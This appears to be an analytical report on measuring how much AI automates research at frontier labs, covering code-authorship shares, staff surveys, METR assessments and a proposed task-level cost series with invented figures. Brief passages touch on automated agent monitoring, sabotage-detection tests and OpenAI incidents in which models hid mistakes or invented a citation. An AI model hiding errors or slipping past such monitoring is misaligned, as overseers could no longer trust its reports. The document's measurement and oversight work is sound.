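OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch's task categories, so we can look at the report's two example tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and OpenAI highlights the growth since then in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of output.

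This is consistent with AI taking over monitoring and leaving people to choose the experiments, but it doesn't show that people still choose them. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates, and planning takes few tokens. An agent could choose an experiment in a paragraph and then write 5,000 lines of code to run it, so planning would be a tiny share of its output even if the agent made every choice in the lab.

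### Counting code

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80 percent conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically.

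Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. Most of the programming at a company that size has nothing to do with training models, and companies may count AI's contributions differently, so a lower figure than another company's doesn't show that Google is less advanced in automating AI research.

Even when AI writes most of the code, people may write as much as before if total output grows enough. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent was 1.6 times the 2024 amount, which would mean that Claude's code came on top of everything people wrote before. If Claude wrote 90 percent, the remainder was only 0.8 times the 2024 amount, so Claude's code would have replaced some of what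 people wrote. Some of the remainder is automatic or unattributed, so people probably write less code than before, but the authorship share alone isn't enough to establish that.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count. Many of its employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equally good. Even good code may be less useful than the code engineers wrote in 2024, because they presumably wrote the most useful parts first when code took more work to write.

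### From eight times the code to how much research?

Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. On that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa works at METR, but the conclusions are his own and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

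A simple version shows why the answer doesn't depend much on the model. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is 1, the value of code and the value of other work multiply:

research output = √code × √other work

When σ is 1, researchers keep dividing their time equally, so other work stays the same and output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. For other values of σ, they change how they divide their time, but the result is similar.

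| Researcher's output after an eightfold rise in code | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line is worth as much as before | 2.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| A line is worth half as much as before | 2.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |

The results are close together because the amount of code is fixed at what Anthropic observed. If σ is low, researchers gain little from extra code, so they would produce this much only if coding had become about 23 times as fast. If σ is 2, a fivefold speed-up is enough.

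If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double a researcher's output, and researchers could use at most twice as much code. If they produced eight times as much, most of it would be wasted. The gain in output also depends on how much of their time researchers originally spent on code. If it was only a fifth, and σ is 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.2, or about 1.5.

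The weak point is the assumption that more code is useful. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter objected that code that is easier to produce lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. The same might be true of research if good ideas are scarce.

Two studies from outside the labs suggest that much of the gain in coding is lost before anything is delivered. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. If research at Anthropic grew with code at the same elasticity, eight times the code would produce about 1.7 times as much research. That is a large extrapolation from ordinary software, but the result is below every figure in the first row of the table.

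At a firm that required its developers to use AI, He et al. (2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a colleague usually has to review. Suppose developers used to spend 30 hours a week writing changes and 10 hours reviewing other people's. If each review takes as long as before, 2.09 times as many changes would take 20.9 hours to review, leaving 19.1 hours for writing. Four times as many would take all 40 hours to review. However fast the AI became, the firm couldn't exceed that number of changes without quicker reviews, fewer reviews or AI reviewers.

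### What staff say about their own speed

Staff surveys avoid the problem of valuing code, because researchers can consider the quality of the work when they estimate how much AI helps them. Their estimates have risen quickly.

| Who answered | AI they were using | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to a METR survey in 2026 | Various | 1.4–2 times |
| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times (median) |
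| Anthropic staff in later informal polls | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | Its most capable internal model | About 12 times |

In the March poll, staff compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction sensibly excludes work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than reported, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

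The last two rows come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, which describes METR's outside assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff answered on Slack without much effort, and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

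An honest survey answer could also be far too high. Suppose AI makes an engineer 23 times as fast at tasks that used to fill half of her working time and doesn't help with the rest. She might well report the average of 23 and 1, which is 12. But work that used to take her 40 hours now takes almost 21, including 20 for the half that AI doesn't help with, so she is only 1.9 times as fast overall.

METR's own estimate for the company is much lower than 12. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the acceleration wasn't due to faster growth in training compute. It attributed about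 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8.

The two numbers have different baselines. Staff compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared Anthropic with an earlier period when its researchers already had some help from AI. Under the cost-share rule, with compute unchanged and labour at a third of research spending, even a true twelvefold gain in labour would yield only about 2.3 times as much research effort.

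METR's estimate deserves more weight than the polls because it starts from what the models can do rather than what staff believe. But readers can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, where performance may have improved faster than on other tasks, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

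Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

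### How researchers divide their time

Chan and colleagues propose that labs record how researchers spend their time. They expect this to take more effort than counting staff or compute, and suggest that outside organisations could develop the time-tracking software. As AI does more of the work, researchers might spend more of their time checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly. Time records could show this change even if job titles and salaries stayed the same.

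Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week monitoring four runs. AI now watches the same runs, and she spends 4 hours checking its alerts. Her monitoring time has fallen by 80 percent, from 5 hours per run to 1. If the lab then starts 20 runs a week, she is back at 20 hours, and a record of total hours would show no change. The lab therefore has to count runs as well as hours.

More time on checking doesn't always mean AI is doing more. A lab might check more carefully after an accident, or because its experiments have become more expensive. Less time on checking is even harder to interpret, because AI may have become more reliable, other AI systems may be doing the checking, or people may have stopped checking. Anthropic already uses AI for much of its agent monitoring. Its systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

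The time record also needs a rule for hours in which a researcher does several things at once. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents simultaneously. If a researcher writes a proposal while four agents work, and stops every ten minutes to answer their questions, the hour could reasonably count as writing, supervision or both.

Multiplying the hours AI frees by the hourly wage overstates the value that people have lost if they do anything useful with those hours. In the example, the engineer no longer spends 16 hours a week on monitoring, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. But the lab still pays her and she does something else with the time, so she has lost $2,400 only if what she does instead is worthless.

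The four hours that remain may also be worth more than the original 20. Suppose one run in ten has a failure that would go unnoticed unless she checked, and each missed failure wastes $50,000 of compute. Checking four runs a week then saves the lab $20,000 on average, or $5,000 per hour of her time. She could bargain for much of this if nobody else could do the checks, but competition would keep her pay near the usual rate if any engineer could. Time records can't be used to tell these cases apart, because she spends four hours on monitoring in both.

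### What the records show about substitution and pay

OpenAI's figures come closest to the ratio of AI work to human work needed to calculate an elasticity of substitution. Its research organisation used less than one hour of agent time per hour of human labour before June 2026, and 3.1 hours by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of agent time may produce far more or far less than an hour of human labour.

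The elasticity also depends on the quality-adjusted price of agents' work relative to people's. If that price halved while the ratio rose 3.1-fold, the elasticity would be log 3.1 / log 2, or about 1.6. If the price fell to a tenth, the elasticity would be about 0.5. The same usage record is therefore consistent with agents and people being either substitutes (elasticity above 1) or complements (below 1).

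OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At $150 an hour, a person costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher used about half that amount in AI and the one at the 90th percentile almost six times as much. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to run the agents. They also count managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers, so they can't be matched to the pay of any one occupation.

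Some evidence suggests that AI is replacing people in one task, helping colleagues with technical problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Better infrastructure could also explain the decline, although researchers were running more experiments, which would otherwise be expected to produce more questions.

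As far as outsiders can tell, the people who used to answer the questions still have jobs. Their pay would reflect the change only if answering questions had been a large part of what they were paid for. AI seems to replace people in single tasks much more often than in whole jobs. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, by Todd, describes an internal Anthropic survey in which one of 18 researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. With so few respondents, the share of all the company's researchers who think so could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about a quarter.

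The companies' published data also omit hours and pay by task, and the people they decided not to hire. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be a closer measure of research output than lines of code or tokens. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an advance and who produced it when a person had the idea and an agent did everything else.

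Sudden restrictions on AI could reveal more about how readily it can be replaced than steady growth in its use does. On August 7, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent. Other models used about 85 percent of what this freed, so the lab evidently had other good uses for its chips. That shows how readily one experiment can replace another. To show how readily people can replace AI, OpenAI would also have to report whether researchers who lost access to an agent they relied on went back to watching the runs themselves, how many hours that took, and which runs they decided to do without.

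## Building a task-level series and reading its trends

The labs' published figures lack hours, pay and results for individual tasks. A lab could collect these by keeping a record of each research task in each quarter. Epoch AI already has a list of tasks, and Chan and colleagues propose several of the measurements. The rest of this design extends their proposals, mostly with methods that statistical offices use for consumer prices.

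### What each row would contain

Each row covers one task in one quarter, such as monitoring training runs in the spring of 2027.

| Column | How a lab could fill it in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | Software uses AI to sort what is on researchers' screens into tasks | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| Checking time | The part of those hours that goes to reviewing AI's work | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
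| Pay per hour | Salary plus new share grants, divided by hours | Extension |
| AI spending | Labels on computing jobs and agent logs show what the AI was doing | Chan and colleagues propose labels by type of use; labels by task are an extension |
| Accepted results | A count of runs monitored, experiments chosen and so on | Extension |
| Defects | Reviewers go back over a random sample of results | Proposed by Chan and colleagues for AI's output; covering people's work is an extension |

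The hours recorded for monitoring will be more accurate than those for choosing experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that software can't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem away from the office. Staff may also object to a program that tracks their screen activity.

Choosing an experiment leaves little trace, so the lab would have to log each choice when someone makes it. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes a similar record for academic research, where journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. A short record kept during the work would let others check those choices. For labs, Chan and colleagues suggest adding a few questions to the sign-off for major decisions: whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without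 much change. The answers would show whether AI was already choosing experiments that researchers only approved.

Pay per hour is the weakest column because, if the same engineer monitors runs and chooses experiments, payroll records the same hourly pay for both tasks. A large lab could try to separate the pay for each task with a hedonic regression. Extra pay for being on call overnight would be a more direct price for monitoring.

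### Two tasks, a year apart

The table compares two tasks in the same quarter of successive years. All the numbers are invented.

| | Monitoring, year 1 | Monitoring, year 2 | Choosing, year 1 | Choosing, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Of which checking AI | 50 | 200 | 20 | 140 |
| Pay per hour | $200 | $190 | $300 | $420 |
| AI spending | $10,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $42,000 |
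| Accepted results | 500 | 900 | 500 | 700 |
| Defects found later | 10 | 27 | 100 | 140 |
| **Cost per accepted result** | **$420** | **$130** | **$620** | **$900** |
| **Human share of cost** | **95%** | **49%** | **97%** | **93%** |

AI now does most of the monitoring. People spend 20 minutes on each run instead of two hours, and two thirds of that time is spent checking the AI. The human cost of a monitored run has fallen from $400 to $63, while the AI cost has risen from $20 to $67. Choosing an experiment still takes people two hours, but the lab now makes 40 percent more of these choices and pays 40 percent more per hour for that work.

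By contrast, average pay across both tasks rose 52 percent, from $250 to $379 an hour, which could suggest that employers are competing much harder for researchers. If the hours spent on each task had stayed the same, average pay would have risen only 22 percent, to $305. The rest of the rise comes from the shift in hours towards the better-paid task. The average also doesn't show that pay for monitoring fell 5 percent, or that people now do 70 percent less of it.

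The human share of total cost isn't very informative either. It falls only from 96 to 86 percent, because the lab spends so much more on people who choose experiments.

### Keeping the series comparable

Statistical offices measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month, and a lab could price a fixed basket of tasks in the same way. At year 1 prices, 500 monitored runs and 500 choices cost $520,000. At year 2 prices they cost $515,000, so the index falls by 1 percent. The change is small because the cost of monitoring a run fell by $290 while the cost of a choice rose by $280. A single index would hide both changes, so the lab should publish the separate rows as well.

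New tasks will appear as AI does more of the work. Suppose the lab adds reviewing agents' transcripts to the basket in year 2. It should price the basket both with and without the new task that year. If the old basket costs $515,000 and the new one $600,000, the extra $85,000 is the price of the added task, not a rise in prices. If the new basket then costs $570,000 in year 3, prices have fallen by 5 percent, and the linked index goes from 99 to 94. Comparing $570,000 with the original $520,000 would show a rise of almost 10 percent.

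When a task disappears, the lab should record whether AI took it over or the lab stopped needing it, since human hours fall to zero in both cases.

The unit of output also has to stay the same. Watching a two-hour test is different work from watching a two-month run on thousands of chips, so the lab should count runs of different sizes separately. It could also keep a set of old logs and have people and the latest AI system diagnose them again every quarter. That would show how the cost of the same diagnosis changes, even if the lab's current runs are getting harder to monitor.

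Defects also affect the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest that reviewers sample a training run's monitoring logs and record how serious each defect was and when someone found it. In the example, the defect rate in monitoring rises from 2 to 3 percent. If each missed failure wastes $5,000 of compute, the cost per sound result falls from $531 to $289, or 46 percent, compared with 69 percent when defects are ignored. Reviewers may need a year to tell which experiment choices were mistakes, so the lab would have to publish provisional figures and revise them.

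Finally, the lab should weight junior and senior staff the same way in every period, so that changes in the staff mix don't affect the pay series. Suppose juniors earned $150 an hour and seniors $250 in year 1, and each group did half of the monitoring. In year 2 they earn $130 and $210, but seniors do three quarters of it. The average falls only from $200 to $190, as in the table. With equal weights in both years it falls to $170, so monitoring pay fell by 15 percent for a constant staff mix.

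### Reading the columns together

A change in one column usually has several possible causes, which the combination of columns narrows down. The directions in the table follow from the theory of how pay responds to automation. They are tendencies, so a lab's figures may not fit any row exactly.

| Reading | Cost per result | Human hours | AI spending | Accepted results | Pay for bottleneck tasks | What would refute the reading |
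|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people | Falls a lot | Fall | Rises | Steady or rise | Usually rises | The missing hours turn up under another task |
| AI assists people without replacing them | Falls somewhat | Steady or rise | Rises | Rise | Steady or rises | A growing share of results involve no human work |
| Hiring boom | Rises | Rise | Steady | Rise | Rises along with all other pay | Pay for other tasks doesn't rise |
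| Cheaper compute | Falls somewhat | Rise with the number of runs | Rises or falls | Rise | Rises or falls | The lab's cost per chip-hour hasn't fallen |
| Fall in demand for research | Steady or falls | Fall | Falls | Fall | Falls | The lab produces as many results as before |

In the invented example, hours, pay and cost per result all rose in the choosing rows, which on their own fit a hiring boom. But a boom should also have raised the pay of people who monitor runs, and their pay fell. The monitoring rows fit the first reading, because hours fell while results rose.

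The lab should still check where the missing hours went. People logged 400 more hours for choosing experiments, and some of that time might have gone to repairing failed runs. Even if all of it did, monitoring would take 700 hours for 900 runs, or about 47 minutes each. That is 61 percent less than the original two hours, so the interpretation would still hold.

Cheaper compute is harder to rule out, because it also makes AI workers cheaper and can be why they replace people. But its direct effect here is small. AI cost $20 per monitored run in year 1, so halving chip prices would have saved $10 if people and AI had kept doing the same work. Most of the $290 fall in cost must have come from people doing less.

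A lab that became careless about monitoring would also appear to have automated it. Engineers would spend less time on each run, and the count of "monitored" runs would keep rising. The defects column should eventually show the problem, but the lab could detect it sooner by planting known faults in trial runs and counting how many it catches. Chan and colleagues propose a related test in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage experiments and the lab measures how often its safeguards detect the sabotage.

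### Estimating substitutability from releases, price cuts and access

The same rows give a rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and people. A convenient form of the definition uses spending:

elasticity = 1 + log (change in AI spending ÷ human spending) / log (change in human price ÷ AI price)

In monitoring, spending on AI rose from 5 percent of spending on people to 105 percent, a 21-fold rise. If the price of a given amount of AI work fell to a tenth while pay fell by 5 percent, people became 9.5 times as expensive relative to AI. The elasticity is then 1 + log 21 / log 9.5, or about 2.4. If AI's price fell to a hundredth, the elasticity is about 1.7. Either value would make AI and people substitutes in monitoring.

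But the lab might have used more AI even at the old price, because engineers had learned to trust it or their manager had told them to use it. To separate the effect of price from everything else, the lab needs changes in AI whose timing has little to do with the task. Three kinds happen fairly often, and repeating the estimate after each change would show whether substitution was becoming easier.

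**Model releases.** A lab can estimate a new model's effect by comparing human hours per result just before and just after staff get it, with tasks the model doesn't help with as a control. Suppose the model helps with monitoring runs but not with choosing experiments. If hours per monitored run fall by 30 percent and hours per chosen experiment fall by 5 percent, the model probably accounts for about 25 points of the fall in monitoring hours. The lab has to use the date staff got access, since it may use a model internally for weeks before the public release. The estimate is too high if engineers put off tedious work until the new model arrives, and too low if they need months to learn how to use it. A release also changes quality and price together, so the estimate measures the effect of a better model rather than the response to price alone.

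A cut in the price of the same model comes closer to the definition of the elasticity. Suppose a lab halves what it charges teams for agents, and teams go from 3 hours of agent time per human hour of monitoring to 5. The elasticity is log(5/3) / log 2, or about 0.7. If six months later the teams have rebuilt their tools around agents and use 9 hours, the elasticity is about 1.6. The same price cut would make AI and people look like complements at first and substitutes later.

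Price cuts cause other problems. A company may cut the price of an old model because a better one has come out. If a lab cuts its internal price because it has spare chips, experiments also become cheaper, and the estimate combines the effects of cheaper AI labour and cheaper experimental compute. Agents may also do work that nobody would have done by hand, which raises the ratio without replacing anyone.

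The cleanest method is staggered access, in which a lab gives a new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. If managers choose the teams, they'll probably start with those that expect to benefit most, and the estimate will be too high for the lab as a whole. As with randomised budgets, sharing between teams would make the estimate too low.

When the lab measures how a new model affects a team's hours, teams that don't have the model yet are a better comparison group than teams that already do, because the savings can grow as engineers learn to use it. Suppose the model saves 0.1 hours of monitoring per run in a team's first month and 0.3 in its second. Team A gets it in January and team B in February. Between January and February, B's monitoring time falls by 0.1 hours per run and A's by another 0.2. Someone who used A as the comparison group would conclude that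 the model had added 0.1 hours per run to B's monitoring time.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research 15 percent more productive to reach their threshold for self-sustaining progress. That gain would be hard to detect from total output, because if the output of similar teams typically varies by about 40 percent, a trial would need over 100 teams in each group to detect it reliably. Hours per monitored run should vary much less, so a lab with 20 teams might learn a good deal about monitoring, even if it learned very little about research as a whole.

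Outsiders can sometimes use interruptions that the labs don't control. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions two from summer 2026. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. An economist could check whether companies that relied heavily on Claude had their engineers work longer hours during the shutdown. But nineteen days is short, and many companies would have postponed the work or switched to another model. The staged release is harder to use because nobody has published how the government selected the organisations that got early access.

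### Early signs, late signs and the last human task

Results on tests of what AI can do usually change first, but Chan and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict real automation from them. The lab's rules may change next. Chan and colleagues propose that labs list which actions, such as starting a training run, AI may take with and without human approval. If a lab begins letting an agent restart stalled runs without asking, the hours engineers spend on that task should fall soon afterwards. The written rules can differ from practice, because a lab may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

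AI spending may also rise early, though some of the increase will go to trials the lab abandons. Human hours and junior hiring will likely respond before pay does. Total headcount may respond last, or not at all if the lab is growing.

Most of these measures record automation that has already happened, so there may be less room to act by the time they look worrying. Anthropic's automation index jumped within six months. If a quarterly series came out three months after each quarter ended, readers could wait six months to learn of a change from the start of a quarter. Labs could publish hours and AI spending monthly, and pay and defects quarterly.

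Another problem is that when people do only one important task, automating it can greatly speed up research but hardly change the number of automated tasks. Suppose a research cycle takes 20 days, of which choosing the next experiment takes 4 and everything else takes 16. AI cuts the 16 days to 1, so a cycle takes 5 days and research goes four times as fast. AI then cuts choosing to a quarter of a day, so a cycle takes 1.25 days and research goes four times as fast again, provided there is enough compute to run the experiments. On a list of 60 tasks, the first step raises the number automated from 0 to 59, and the second raises it from 59 to 60.

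Chan and colleagues make the same point about their own metrics, and give high-level research direction as an example of the last task left to humans. Weighting tasks by cost would help, because the remaining human task tends to become expensive. In the invented example, choosing experiments rises from 60 to 84 percent of spending on the two tasks. A lab could also publish the length of its research cycle and test AI on the remaining human tasks every month. More fundamentally, Epoch AI notes that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off runaway progress.

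### Who could collect what

Chan and colleagues divide the work between companies, governments and outside organisations, and rate how sensitive each kind of information is.

| Information | Who could collect it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Companies, with software from outsiders | Low to moderate |
| Capital share of research spending | Companies; governments in confidence | Moderate |
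| Headcount and pay | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI's work | Companies | Moderate to high |
| What AI may do without approval | Companies | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in major decisions | Companies, with surveys designed by outsiders; governments in confidence | High |
| How labs divide their compute | Companies; governments in confidence; outsiders can estimate it | High |

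They also recommend that companies compare automation in safety research with automation in research that makes models more capable. A task-level series could do this by recording which team each result came from. If AI cut the cost of monitoring for the team that trains the largest models but not for the safety team, the gap between the two kinds of research might widen.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly ask for disclosures about the lab as a whole. They want annual research spending, how it is divided among staff, experiments and research inference, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and juniors from seniors. They also suggest open-ended interviews with lab staff about where AI still falls short as a researcher. In a separate note, two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, write that labs released a lot of useful data in the preceding six months but could release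 much more.

A task-level series would make one item on the list much easier to produce. Measuring how fast research effort is growing requires removing price changes from total spending. Cunningham and colleagues say no standard price index is suitable, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so they ask labs to build their own. Suppose a lab's spending triples while compute, two thirds of the total, becomes 30 percent cheaper and pay rises 20 percent. Average input prices have fallen by about 16 percent, so research effort has grown 3.6-fold. Hourly pay with seniority held constant is one of the two prices this calculation needs.

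### Secrecy and misreporting

Publishing figures for compute or major decisions would reveal a lab's strategy to its competitors. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training. Industry-wide totals would reveal less about each lab, but there are few frontier labs. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A government could publish growth rates instead of totals, or wait a year before publishing the most sensitive columns. Only a few people at a lab may choose its largest experiments, so publishing the average pay for that task could reveal individual salaries.

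Companies might also report false numbers. Chan and colleagues think companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations collect or check the data. A lab that is raising money may instead overstate automation to convince investors that its research will soon run without people.

A complete set of rows would be harder to falsify than a single index. Hours across all tasks have to add up to the hours on the payroll, and AI spending has to match the computing bill. A lab could hide the 700-hour drop in monitoring only by taking hours from another task, which would then look more automated than it was. Auditors would still have to check the labels, since a lab could record spending on research agents as product testing.

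### What laws and companies require so far

No law seems to require anything like this series. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they can do this without saying how much of their research AI does. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that labs have automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or the number of improvements that came from AI's ideas.

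Some companies have started to publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's index is the closest to a task-level series, but it has no prices. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators see about as much of its internal systems as its own risk staff can. OpenAI reported six incidents in which its models, for example, hid mistakes or invented a citation, and set out a process for reporting future ones. Such reports could supply data for the defects column, but the industry has no common reporting standard, so two companies' counts wouldn't be comparable.

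DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government and the public to see more of how labs automate research. If slowing AI development becomes necessary, they would start by defining the level of automation at which severe risks are likely. Regulators could enforce such a threshold only with a reliable measure of automation.

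Anthropic has drafted a federal AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside reviews. Reporting on automated research isn't on the list. But the framework behind the bill covers developers that build very large models and either spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research or earn more than $500 million from AI. Applying the spending test would require an agreed definition of research spending, and labs would need the same definition to report comparable cost shares.

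Some proposals would limit automated research directly. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations from November that would let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors. In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, limit the growth of a lab's capabilities or research inputs and require "meaningful human oversight". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think these powers would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

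Such a rule would give labs a reason to keep a person nominally in charge of every task. An engineer who approved each of an agent's decisions in ten seconds might formally satisfy it. The time she spent checking each result would show how little she was doing, as long as the lab recorded it honestly.
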